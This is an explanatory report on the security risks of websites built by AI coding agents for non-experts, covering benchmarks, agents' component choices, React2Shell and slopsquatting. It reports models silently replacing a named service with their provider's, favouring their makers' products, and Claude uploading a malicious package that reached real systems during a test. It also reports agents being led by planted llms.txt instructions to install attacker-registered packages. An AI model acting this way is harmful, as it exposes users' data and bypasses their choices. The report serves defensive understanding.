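A general reminder is still worth including because it is easy to add and helped the reasoning models. But every agent in the league gets the same reminder, so the best score of 37% already includes any benefit from it. The league has no comparison group without the reminder, so its results can't show how much the reminder helps current models.

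### Whether the chosen tasks overstate the risk

These tests include only tasks where a security mistake is possible, and in each SusVibes task a programmer once made one. Much of what people ask of an agent, such as moving a button or rewording a reminder, doesn't carry that risk. A secure score of 37% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of all the agent's code is unsafe.

The SusVibes results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The researchers selected only features whose first version had a security flaw, so the programmers who wrote those versions would score zero. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same new tasks, as the experiments with human participants did. In those experiments, even the people without AI often wrote insecure code.

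The objection applies less to BaxBench, which starts with common kinds of app and then identifies what could go wrong with each. It includes only apps with potential vulnerabilities, but almost any site with logins and stored data has those, including the physiotherapist's.

The agent also has to get many things right for her site to be secure. Suppose there are ten points where it could make a serious mistake, and it handles each correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%. So even if the agent fails at a typical point far less often than in these benchmarks, the whole site could still be more dangerous than she would accept.

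Some features of the tests make agents look better than they would if she used them. BaxBench gives the models an exact technical specification. When Vero and colleagues instead gave three models a description in ordinary prose, the share of working programs fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, and the share that were both working and secure fell by 2 to 4. Her single sentence contains much less detail than those descriptions. SusVibes checks for one known type of flaw per task and doesn't count any others the agent adds. Its agents also work inside mature projects, where they can read how the existing code handles logins, as Fable 5.1 did in Home Assistant. A new booking site has no such code unless the scaffolding provides it.

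Researchers can estimate everyday risk directly only by examining code that people have actually used. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examines Copilot's code in public projects for every type of weakness instead of one chosen in advance. In *Trust but Verify?* (2026), Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala look for signs of insecure code in changes that autonomous agents have proposed to software projects. Another programmer may review the code in such projects, but no programmer will review the physiotherapist's site.

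### Results by framework

Most of these tests give the agent little choice of components. A SusVibes task comes with a finished project, and BaxBench specifies the framework and lists packages and their versions. The scores therefore mainly reflect the code a model writes around components someone else picked.

BaxBench repeats every app in 14 frameworks, which shows how the choice of framework affects the code. Models did best in popular languages such as Python and JavaScript. In less common or more complex frameworks, such as Actix for the language Rust and Lumen for PHP, they wrote fewer working programs, and a larger share of the working ones had vulnerabilities.

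The amount of extra code needed for security also varied by framework. Across the benchmark, secure programs were on average 5.9% longer than programs that worked but were successfully attacked. The difference was about 10% in Express, a JavaScript framework, and under 1% in aiohttp, a Python one. When an agent picks a framework for a non-expert, it therefore also affects how likely it is to make security mistakes in the rest of the app.

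## Which frameworks and services agents choose

The physiotherapist leaves the choice of components to her agent. Agents keep picking the same few products, so a flaw in one of them exposes many sites at once. Agents also write some parts themselves, such as the login, and no outside company maintains those parts.

The most detailed records of agents' choices come from Amplifying, a company that studies coding agents and sells private benchmarks to makers of programming tools. These customers want to know whether agents recommend their products, so Amplifying benefits if agents' choices seem important. But it has published the prompts, responses and analysis code from its main study, so others can check the counts.

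### What Claude Code picked when nobody named a product

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) wrote 100 requests, with five wordings for each of 20 jobs such as payments, login and hosting. None named a product. Typical requests were "how do i deploy this?" and "add user authentication".

The researchers ran the requests in four small starter projects: a project-management site in Next.js (a JavaScript framework for whole websites), a data service in FastAPI, an invoicing app that runs entirely in the visitor's browser, and a command-line tool. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered every applicable request three times, for a total of 2,430 responses. The researchers restored the project to its original state after each response.

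A separate copy of Claude Code read each response and extracted its main recommendation, or "pick". It found a clear pick in 2,073 responses. In over half of the others, the agent had asked a question or requested permission instead. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand and found about 85% accurate. Some responses only gave advice, so the agent did not always install its pick.

For some jobs, the agent nearly always picked the same product. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, got 152 of 162 picks (94%), and the payment service Stripe got 64 of 70 (91%). For hosting, the agent picked Vercel, the company behind Next.js, in every JavaScript project where it made a pick. It never chose Amazon, Microsoft or Google as the host. Extraction errors are unlikely to explain results this lopsided, but they matter more for jobs where the picks were spread over several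 products.

The choices were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated a request word for word, all three runs gave the same tool 73% of the time.

The study is less informative about frameworks, because each starter project already had one. Ong lists Next.js among the tools that Claude Code settles on for JavaScript, but a starter project written in Next.js can't test that. He also notes that OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggested Next.js for websites, and that people copy such suggestions into templates. The physiotherapist may get Next.js because of a template, a guide or the model's own tendency, and she couldn't tell which.

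### A newer model and a rival agent

Amplifying repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and published the results in July 2026 as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The table shows the most common answer for several jobs a booking site might need done. "Home-made" means the agent wrote the feature itself.

| Job | Three earlier models, February | Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
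| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Sending email | Resend, 63% | Resend, 52% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Login | Home-made, 48% | Home-made, 64% |
| Temporary storage for speed (caching) | Redis, 42% | Home-made, 57% |

Vercel was still the hosting pick every time for the Next.js project, but its share fell to 47% for the browser-only app. The larger change was towards custom code, which made up 21% of Fable 5's picks, compared with 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Opus 4.8 used custom code almost as often as Fable 5, so the change isn't limited to one model.

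In March 2026, *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. The comparison used five starter projects and 12 jobs, most of them different from the earlier ones. Ong reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand and corrected 224 picks that software had extracted.

Claude Code and Codex had the same most common choice for seven of the 12 jobs, and for six of those seven it was to write their own code. Claude Code wrote its own code for user permissions in 81% of responses, and Codex did so in 55%. The exception was the project in Ruby on Rails, an older framework, where both agents usually chose Pundit, an established permissions package. Agents can therefore choose a well-known package over home-made security code, at least where the framework makes that package the obvious choice.

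### Why agents prefer some tools

Models tend to reproduce what they saw often in training, and Ong considers this the strongest influence on an agent's choices. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 Python tasks that did not name a package. Each model used only 32 to 39 different packages across all 525 tasks. NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

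The instructions told the models to use an outside package, which may have encouraged unnecessary packages, but the researchers found similar preferences with other wordings. They also asked each model 100 times to start a web server project. Across the models, 88% of responses used Flask, a 2010 framework, and 9% used FastAPI, a 2018 framework that was gaining users faster.

Models' recommendations did not reliably predict what they would build with. Twist and colleagues had models rank programming languages for five kinds of project. In 33 of 40 cases, a model's top recommendation differed from the language it used most. These models are now old, and none worked as an agent. The researchers mention early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of packages in established projects.

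More recent training data can't explain every difference in which tools models choose. For the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose the database toolkit Prisma in 79% of picks, while Opus 4.6 never chose it and always used its newer rival Drizzle. Ong and Vikati attributed such shifts to more recent training data, but Amplifying's July study lists the same cutoff, August 2025, for both models. Some other difference in how Anthropic trained them is probably responsible.

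Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, also found a mismatch between cloud providers' market shares and how often models choose them. The paper cites a market report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. Over 30% of the code that seven models wrote for cloud hosting used Amazon, but only 2% used Azure. Market share is only a rough guide to how often a service appears in training data, but a gap this large suggests that something else also affects the models' choices.

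The study gave models 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, such as speech recognition and email. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80. Telling the models to be fair and objective made no significant difference.

Most of the prompts included existing code for the model to debug, translate or extend. In 2% of the responses to these prompts, the model replaced a service in the code with another provider's without being asked. One of the researchers had run into this when Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked to fix a speech program, replaced a free package with a paid Google service. In a test with human participants, 87% did not notice such a replacement. For a clinic, the result could be worse than an unexpected bill, since patients' details might go to a company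 with which the physiotherapist has no agreement. Explicitly telling the model to keep the named service made replacements considerably less common, but the physiotherapist would need to know the service's name.

The existing project also strongly affects what agents choose. In Amplifying's July study, the most common pick for 13 of the 20 jobs varied with the starter project. Ong quotes instructions in which Claude Code's maker tells the agent to follow a project's existing patterns and use its existing packages. In a new project, the scaffolding or the agent's first few choices may therefore determine many of the later ones.

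Agents may also avoid services that require an account. When Amplifying asked for a login in the browser-only app, Fable 5 wrote in one run that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". It instead wrote a login that ran in the browser, designed so that Supabase could replace it later. Amplifying concludes that Supabase lost the pick solely because it required sign-up, but a model's own explanation is too weak to support that conclusion, and Supabase was chosen in other runs. Stripe also requires an account, yet Fable 5 chose it every time it picked a payment service. The account requirement probably matters most where the agent can write a plausible substitute, as it can for a login but not for a card payment.

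A model may also favour products its maker owns. Codex recommended Statsig, a service OpenAI had bought, in 27% of its responses about switching features on and off, while Claude Code never made it the main choice. Claude Code recommended Bun, a tool Anthropic had bought for running JavaScript, in 63% of relevant responses, compared with 13% for Codex. The Bun figures come from 30 responses per agent, and neither comparison shows the reason for the preference.

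*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf et al., 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark designed to separate a model's favouritism towards its own provider's services from the general popularity of those services. It has 20 scenarios, including accounts with passwords, in which several providers offer comparable services. The researchers tested ten models, each tied to one of the providers, and three independent models. A model's bias is the share of its code that uses its own provider's services minus the share of the independent models' code that uses them, averaged over the scenarios.

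Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias when they wrote single pieces of code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, choosing Google 18.8 percentage points more often than the independent models did. When the models worked as agents writing ten-file projects, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points, and all seven affiliated models in that test leaned towards their own provider. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the bias in some and increased it in others.

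Early choices also tended to last. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90% of its provider choices in later files that had no technical need to use the same provider. The 90% includes cases where the model would have chosen Google anyway, so the first choice probably caused only part of it. VIBench included no Anthropic models, and the researchers stress that their results don't reveal intent.

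None of these preferences makes a product unsafe. Some of the tools that agents favour are among the best maintained, and Twist and colleagues list reliability as a benefit of established packages. But a component's popularity, convenience and ownership are poor guides to whether it suits a builder who can't maintain it.

### When the agent writes the login itself

Of Fable 5's 44 login picks, 28 (64%) were home-made. The earlier models ranged from 42% to 52%, but with so few picks, some of the rise could be chance. When Amplifying checked home-made picks by hand in February, about a fifth were ambiguous. Even so, agents clearly write their own login code often.

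"Home-made" covers several kinds of code. For the FastAPI project in February, all three models always wrote their own login, but they used existing packages to scramble passwords and to sign the tokens that identify a logged-in user. Ong and Vikati call this "raw crypto", which makes it sound riskier than it is, because the models didn't invent their own encryption. They did have to decide how long a login lasts, how users reset a forgotten password and what happens after repeated wrong guesses. A ready-made login service largely takes care of these decisions.

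The browser-only logins are much worse. In July, 60% of login picks for the invoicing app relied on localStorage, a small store that a browser keeps on the visitor's own computer. If the booking site worked this way, the page would ask for a password, check it with code running in the browser, and write a note such as "logged in: yes" into localStorage. The page would then display the treatment notes whenever the browser found that note.

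An attacker controls his own browser, so he can use its built-in tools to write "logged in: yes" without a password. He can also change the page's code to skip the check. If the treatment notes are in an online database and only the page blocks strangers, he can ignore the page and request the notes directly from the database.

The browser-only login fails because no server checks anything. With a real login, a server that the visitor doesn't control compares the password with its own record and issues a token that nobody else can forge. The server then checks that token, and what its owner may see, every time before it sends data. A site can even keep the token in localStorage, although that has its own risks.

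The starter project explains part of this result, because the invoicing app had no server and, without an outside service, the agent could only put the check in the browser. A browser-only login is reasonable as a stand-in during development, and the run that mentioned Supabase described how to replace it. About a third of all the features Fable 5 built itself came with a note naming a product that could replace them later. A programmer can act on such a note, but the physiotherapist gets a login form that appears to work and may publish the site before she understands why the note matters.

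As a simple test, she can create an account on her laptop and try to log in to it from her phone. If the login fails, the account probably exists only in the laptop's browser. But a successful login proves little, because a password written into the page's code would work on both devices.

In Ong's comparison, Codex and Claude Code each left a similar stand-in when asked to give users different levels of access. Codex built a demonstration login, with home-page links for signing in under each role, and offered to replace it with a proper service. Claude Code wrote detailed permission rules but left a placeholder for the function that identifies the current user. Both agents disclosed what was missing. If the physiotherapist published Codex's version unchanged, a visitor could presumably sign in under the role with full control.

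### One flaw in many new apps

Ready-made components avoid some of these mistakes, but every site that uses one shares its flaws. The clearest recent case is CVE-2025-55182, also called React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components. React is a widely used JavaScript package for building web pages, and Next.js is built on it. React Server Components, a newer part of React, lets some of a page's code run on the server.

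When a visitor clicks a button, the browser may need to call a function on the server. React packs the call into a web request, and the server unpacks it and runs the function. The faulty versions did not properly check the structure of what they unpacked, so an attacker could send a malformed request that made the server run his code. He needed no account, and Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) notes that a single request could be enough. The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10.0. On the booking site, the attacker's code could have read the database key and then every patient's notes.

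Newly created Next.js apps were vulnerable. The security company Wiz tested an app made with create-next-app, the standard command for starting a Next.js project, and built for public use with no code changes. Wiz's attack worked nearly every time, according to its *Critical Vulnerabilities in React and Next.js*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also lists the default app as exploitable. The React developers warned in their announcement that an app could be vulnerable if it supported Server Components, even if it defined no server functions (React, 2025).

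Exposure depended on the version and the scaffolding, though. *Security Advisory* (Story and Markbåge, 2025) lists Next.js 15 and 16 as affected when an app used the App Router, the framework's newer way of organising pages. The flaw did not affect stable releases of version 14, which Amplifying used for its starter project, or React apps that run only in the browser. TanStack Start, which new Lovable projects use, was not on React's list of affected frameworks.

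This means that on 2 December 2025, an agent could have built an app with the newest version of Next.js, no known vulnerabilities and no mistakes in its own code, and the app would still have been open to a complete takeover. React disclosed the flaw and released a fix the next day. From then on, an app's safety depended on how quickly somebody updated it. Agents that choose outdated versions add to this problem.

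Attackers exploited the flaw quickly. Wiz reports that Amazon saw groups linked to China trying out early attack code on 4 December, and Wiz itself found its first compromised systems from the morning of 5 December. Some intruders looked for passwords to cloud accounts, and others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency response centre (JPCERT/CC), describes an investigation of one compromised server, which many different attackers had exploited within days. Some of them left behind a tool for controlling the machine remotely, which updating React would not have removed.

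Wiz found vulnerable versions in 39% of the cloud environments it had data on. These environments are organisations' cloud accounts, not websites, and some of the vulnerable software may not have been reachable from the internet. No source reports how many of the affected apps an AI agent had built. The flaw was in React's own code, so it would have affected a professional's Next.js site in the same way. Agents increase the number of sites with the same components, and the owners may not know that their sites use React.

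### How popularity also speeds up repairs

The attention that makes popular software attractive to attackers also helps to defend it. Lachlan Davidson reported the React flaw on 29 November, and Meta, which created React, confirmed it the next day. The developers had a fix by 1 December and spent two days testing it with hosting companies and other projects before they told the public.

Many sites therefore had some protection as soon as the flaw became known. Cloudflare (2025), which filters traffic for many websites, announced on 3 December that it was blocking the attack for all customers whose traffic passed through its filter, including those on free plans. According to its *React2Shell Security Bulletin*, Vercel also added filters and stopped customers from publishing new versions of their sites with the vulnerable software. A physiotherapist whose agent had chosen Vercel would have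 benefited without doing anything. Few companies would have done this for an obscure framework, and none could have done it for a login system that exists on only one site.

Filters give only temporary protection. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists rules added to block ways around the first ones, and React, Cloudflare and Vercel all told site owners to update even if they had filters. Story and Markbåge advised anyone whose site was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December, little more than a day after the announcement, to replace the site's passwords and keys.

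Scrutiny continued after the first repair, and by 11 December Next.js' *Security Update 2025-12-11* (2025) described two more flaws in the same part of React. One could reveal parts of an app's source code, including any password written directly into it. Each discovery makes the framework safer in the long run but requires everyone who uses it to update again.

A breach at a popular host could also affect many customers at once. In April 2026, someone gained unauthorised access to some of Vercel's internal systems, according to Vercel's *Security Bulletins*.

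For a non-expert, a popular, maintained component is usually still a better choice than a home-made one, as long as somebody installs the updates. Next.js now announces security releases in advance so that teams can plan for them (Imm, Story and Silbermann, 2026, *July 2026 Security Release*). The physiotherapist has no team and probably doesn't read the Next.js blog. Five days after the React flaw became public, Vercel announced that its AI agent could prepare the update for vulnerable projects as a "pull request", a proposed change that the site's owner still has to accept.

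## Package names that AI models invent

React2Shell was a flaw in a real package, but an agent adding smaller packages to the booking site may also write the name of a package that nobody has published. Usually the installation fails. But neither npm nor PyPI reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*), so an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone's agent to install the attacker's code. According to Vaughan (2026), Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word "slopsquatting" for this kind of attack.

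### Why invented names look real and recur

A language model does not look a package up when it writes the name. It writes what is likely to come next, and package names follow such regular patterns that a wrong name can be almost as likely as the right one. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 used two packages to set up monitoring for a program, "@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node" and "@opentelemetry/auto". The first exists and the second does not. (An outsider could not register this particular name, because the part before the slash belongs to an organisation.)

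A package name that a model invents only once is useless to an attacker, because he can register it only after it has appeared. He needs names that models will give to many users. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how he could collect the output of popular models at scale and register the names that appear most often. Churilov's search of this kind, across five models, cost about $1,160.

Models from different companies often invent the same name, and Churilov suggests two reasons. The models learn from many of the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. They also apply naming conventions too broadly. For example, programmers who use the Ember framework write names such as "@ember/service" in their code, so models try to install them as packages, although Ember supplies those parts only inside its main package.

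The researcher Bar Lanyado showed early on that a package name that models repeatedly invent could attract downloads. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented names recurred. One was "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong name for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of them probably came from automated scanners, and people could have guessed the name without a model's help, but even a small fraction of that number would be useful to an attacker.

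### How often it happens

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues. They used 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the questions they gave the models came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and an AI model wrote the rest. They counted a package name in the answers as invented if it was missing from their lists of PyPI and npm packages.

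By that test, 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names. Most of these (81%) appeared in the output of only one model, but about 39,000 appeared in the output of at least two.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. In November he checked each name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and confirmed that the package had not existed when the model named it. He also excluded a common false alarm, in which a name seems to be invented only because a Python program uses a different name from the package that supplies it (a program that says "import yaml" needs a package called PyYAML). The table's second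 column gives the share of all package mentions that were invented, and the last two give the share of responses with at least one invented name.

| Model | Package mentions | Python responses | JavaScript responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
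| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini's last two figures are low partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the questions.

DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov tested no small open models, which may still be much worse. The commercial models have not clearly improved since 2024. They seem to invent package names at slightly lower rates, but Churilov's corrections lowered the rates he measured by about a fifth, and he applied them only to the new data.

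The physiotherapist's site would probably be written in JavaScript, where at most about one response in a hundred contained an invented name. Her risk may be lower still, because a booking site mostly needs common features such as a calendar, and the popular packages for those appear often in models' training data.

How the invented names are distributed matters more to an attacker. All five models have 104 invented names in common. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Just over half of the 104 differ by one character from the name of a registered package. The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the names. When Churilov sent an earlier version of his list to PyPI's security team, they told him that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names. The security company Socket judged that 12 of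 the JavaScript names were available to register.

Even the 104 shared names are rare, each appearing on average about once in every 7,700 responses. An attacker who registered one would reach almost nobody in a small group of users, but agents now install packages for millions of people.

### Agents that can look a name up

All of these rates come from models that answered a single question without tools. A coding agent can search the registry first, or try to install the package and read the error message. TrendAI, the AI business of the security company Trend Micro, has shown that agents also invent package names, and that a "module not found" error may follow moments later, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. There seems to be no published rate for agents that can query a registry.

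The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested defences on eight models, some very small. Without a defence, the models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, reduced the share to 11.5%. A capable agent that reads error messages should do far better.

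The agent's loop filters out most invented names, because the installation fails if nobody has registered the name, and the agent then looks for something else. But if an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the agent carries on. The attacker's package may even do the job the agent wanted, in which case the physiotherapist's calendar works and she has no reason to suspect anything.

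### What has happened so far

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered "react-codeshift" on npm. The name seems to be a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a set of 47 AI-written "skills", instruction files that tell an agent how to do a particular job, added to a public project in October 2025. By the time he registered the name, 237 projects contained an instruction to run it. The name had been invented only once, since nearly all of these projects were copies of the first. One user had put it into more than 30 projects.

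The instruction used npx, a command that downloads a package and runs it in one step. Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift before an attacker did, and his package was empty. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because scanners and mirror sites collect them all. Such downloads usually stop after that, but react-codeshift continued to get between one and four a day. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the instructions, which is likely, though download counts alone can't rule out a few curious people.

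An agent can also pick up a nonexistent package name from documentation. Some websites now have a file called llms.txt, which the non-profit web archive Common Crawl describes as a small, curated map of the site for language models. On a software company's site, the file often includes installation commands. In August 2026, researchers at Pandex reported on these files at 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, a file pointed to a package or web address that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

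Pandex registered some of the names and published packages that did nothing except report back when someone installed them. The first report arrived after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Within an hour, one came from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents that installed the packages.

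This was a demonstration, and many of the names were probably not AI inventions. TechRadar's list of possible causes includes human error, renamed packages, copying mistakes and documentation made up by an AI. Even an agent that never invented a name would have followed these instructions. It is also unclear how many agents read such files. Common Crawl cites a test by the marketing software company Semrush, which monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits to the file from four well-known AI crawlers. But those crawlers gather pages in bulk, whereas a coding agent opens a product's documentation when it needs to install that product.

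Tom's Hardware adds that Pandex found one case in which someone had already used this trick with real malware, though not necessarily with a name that a model had invented.

Churilov has the best evidence on the invented names themselves. Of his 2,282 names, 25 were registered within about six months. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the other 22, whose owners may be attackers, researchers or programmers who chose the name by coincidence. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages before he ran his tests. Attackers may have chosen those names because models kept suggesting them, or because people make the same mistakes.

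An error also left his list of shared names public for six months, creating an unintended experiment. Attackers could have used the list to target users of all five models. Strangers registered about 1% of the names on it, the same share as for the names he had kept private. This is weak evidence that attackers are not hurrying to claim invented names, because one archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads and the study was too small to detect an increase unless the share rose to at least about 10%.

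The clearest case of hostile code reaching strangers' computers by this route was an accident during a test of an AI model. According to the security company Sophos, Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that wasn't on PyPI, and uploaded a malicious package under that name. Claude was supposed to be attacking a simulated company, but 15 real systems downloaded the package in about an hour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this incident and two others.

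There still seems to be no public case of a vibe coder losing data because a model invented a package name. That may change, since the attack takes few resources and works in demonstrations. For now, the physiotherapist has more reason to worry about a missing access rule than about slopsquatting.

### When the invented name exists

Checking that a package exists before installing it has the same weakness as the agent's loop, and remedies built into the model can have it too. In *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues train models not to invent names, using the registry to tell real names from false ones. They note that if an attacker registered invented names in advance, the model would learn to treat those packages as genuine.

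A better check uses the registry's information about a package, called its metadata. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an experimental agent that extracts every package name from a model's code, matches the names used in the code to the packages that supply them, and judges each package by its metadata. If a package looks invented, the agent has the model try again with more varied output, and eventually passes the request to another model.

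A package's age is probably the most useful metadata. A model can't have learned about a package that did not exist when its training ended, so if it recalls a name from memory and the package is only a month old, the match is suspicious. Age is less informative when the agent found the name in recent documentation. An attacker can also get around an age check by registering a name and waiting until the package is no longer new.

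Download counts are easier to misread. Lanyado's "huggingface-cli" had 30,000 downloads, which would have made it look like an established tool, but the package did nothing. A link to source code is reassuring only if the code belongs to the package's publisher, because an attacker can link to somebody else's project. The most helpful check is to find the software's official website and see which package it lists for installation, though even that can fail. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and getting an error because the package they named had never been published.

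If someone had registered that name, he would have seen a message with the package's name and version, asking whether to proceed. He investigates malicious packages for a living, yet he writes that he would have agreed, as everyone does, and that nothing in the message distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool. The physiotherapist may never see the message, because her agent can answer it for her. If she did see it, to judge the package she would have to know that packages have a publisher and a history, where to find them, and what the calendar package should be called.

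So somebody else has to make the check for her. An app builder could refuse any package that first appeared in the past month unless someone at the company had approved it. This rule would occasionally block a good new package, but a booking site can almost always use an older one.

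## Outdated and vulnerable package versions

Even if a calendar package is genuine and popular and has been around for years, the agent can install a version with a published security hole on the physiotherapist's site. How often agents install old versions depends largely on whether they write a version number from memory or let the package manager (the program that installs packages) look up the newest release in the registry.

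### Versions from memory and versions from the registry

When an agent runs "npm install react", npm finds the latest release, installs it and records it in the manifest, so the model doesn't have to supply a version number. But if the agent writes the manifest itself, or runs "npm install react@19.3.1", the number usually comes from the model's training data. Old releases tend to appear more often in that data because people have had years to mention them in tutorials, forum answers and manifests.

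*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting delay in ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model, the median package version was released between 9 and 31 months before the training data ended. Newer training data did not help much. Qwen3.5 had the most recent data, up to January 2026, but the longest delay, with a median version from June 2023.

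The models also tended to choose the same old versions. For requests, a Python package for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers they wrote were 2.31.0, although the package has more than 50 releases. As with frameworks, one flaw can therefore affect many unrelated projects.

About 11% of the versions did not exist. The image-processing package OpenCV, for example, has four-part version numbers such as 4.8.0.74, but several models wrote 4.8.0. An invented version is usually less dangerous than an invented package name, because a stranger would have to take over an account to publish a new version of somebody else's package. The installation fails, whereas a real version with a security hole often installs without an error.

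### A thousand Python questions

Wang and colleagues built the PinTrace benchmark from 1,000 Python questions on Stack Overflow. They limited the most popular packages so that these would not dominate, and ended up with 267 packages. Each has had at least one CVE, so the benchmark excludes packages that have never had one.

Each model answered every question under two prompts. Under one, it had to put a version number beside each line that loads a package, and 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known CVE. Under the other, it had to provide the code and a manifest, which is closer to what an agent produces, and the range was 21.8% to 44.3%.

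Most of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical. For each model, at least 72% of the CVEs were public before its training data ended. The models may well have been trained on descriptions of these flaws but may still be unable to identify which versions each flaw affects.

Outdated memory explains only part of these results, though. In the manifests, GPT-5.4 specified a version for 6% of packages. The researchers assumed the rest were the latest release as of February 2026, since a package manager would install that version. Yet 28% of GPT-5.4's tasks included a known CVE. Even if every version it specified was vulnerable, more than half of its vulnerable packages must have been latest releases.

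The most common vulnerable choice was version 6.0.1 of the Django framework, which came up 400 times across all ten models. GPT-5.4's share of those must come from the researchers' rule for missing versions, because its training data ended months before that release and it wrote no version newer than its data. The latest release of a package can have a known flaw because nobody has fixed it yet, or because the fix came out just after the researchers collected their data.

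### Changes to real projects

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in real software. The researchers, from Purdue University, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Five agents, including Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, proposed 53,277 of the changes, and people proposed the rest. The researchers checked each version that a change added or updated, and counted a vulnerability only if it was already public when the change was proposed.

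Agents chose a known-vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, but for 37% of them, compared with 13% for people, the fix required moving to a new major version, which can break existing code.

Agents also removed fewer vulnerable dependencies than people did. They removed 826 and introduced 924, a net increase of 98, while people removed 1,975 and introduced 659. However, 23% of the vulnerabilities that people introduced were critical, compared with 12% for agents.

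These differences may partly reflect the work each group was given, since somebody who sets out to repair vulnerable packages will remove more of them than an agent adding a feature. For this reason, Singla and colleagues use the human figures only as context. The projects also had established manifests and experienced maintainers, and the physiotherapist has neither.

### Agents that can look versions up

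The closest test to her situation is Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*. They gave agents 60 short feature requests that named no package, such as a request for a script to do heavy numerical calculations. The requests covered six package sources. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did every task three times.

The researchers call a dependency stale if its entry in the manifest rules out the latest stable release. If the latest version of requests is 2.34.2, an entry for exactly 2.31.0 is stale, but one for "2.31.0 or later" is not. The table shows how many runs had a stale entry for the package that the task was designed around, excluding runs in which the agent didn't use that package.

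| Source of packages | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
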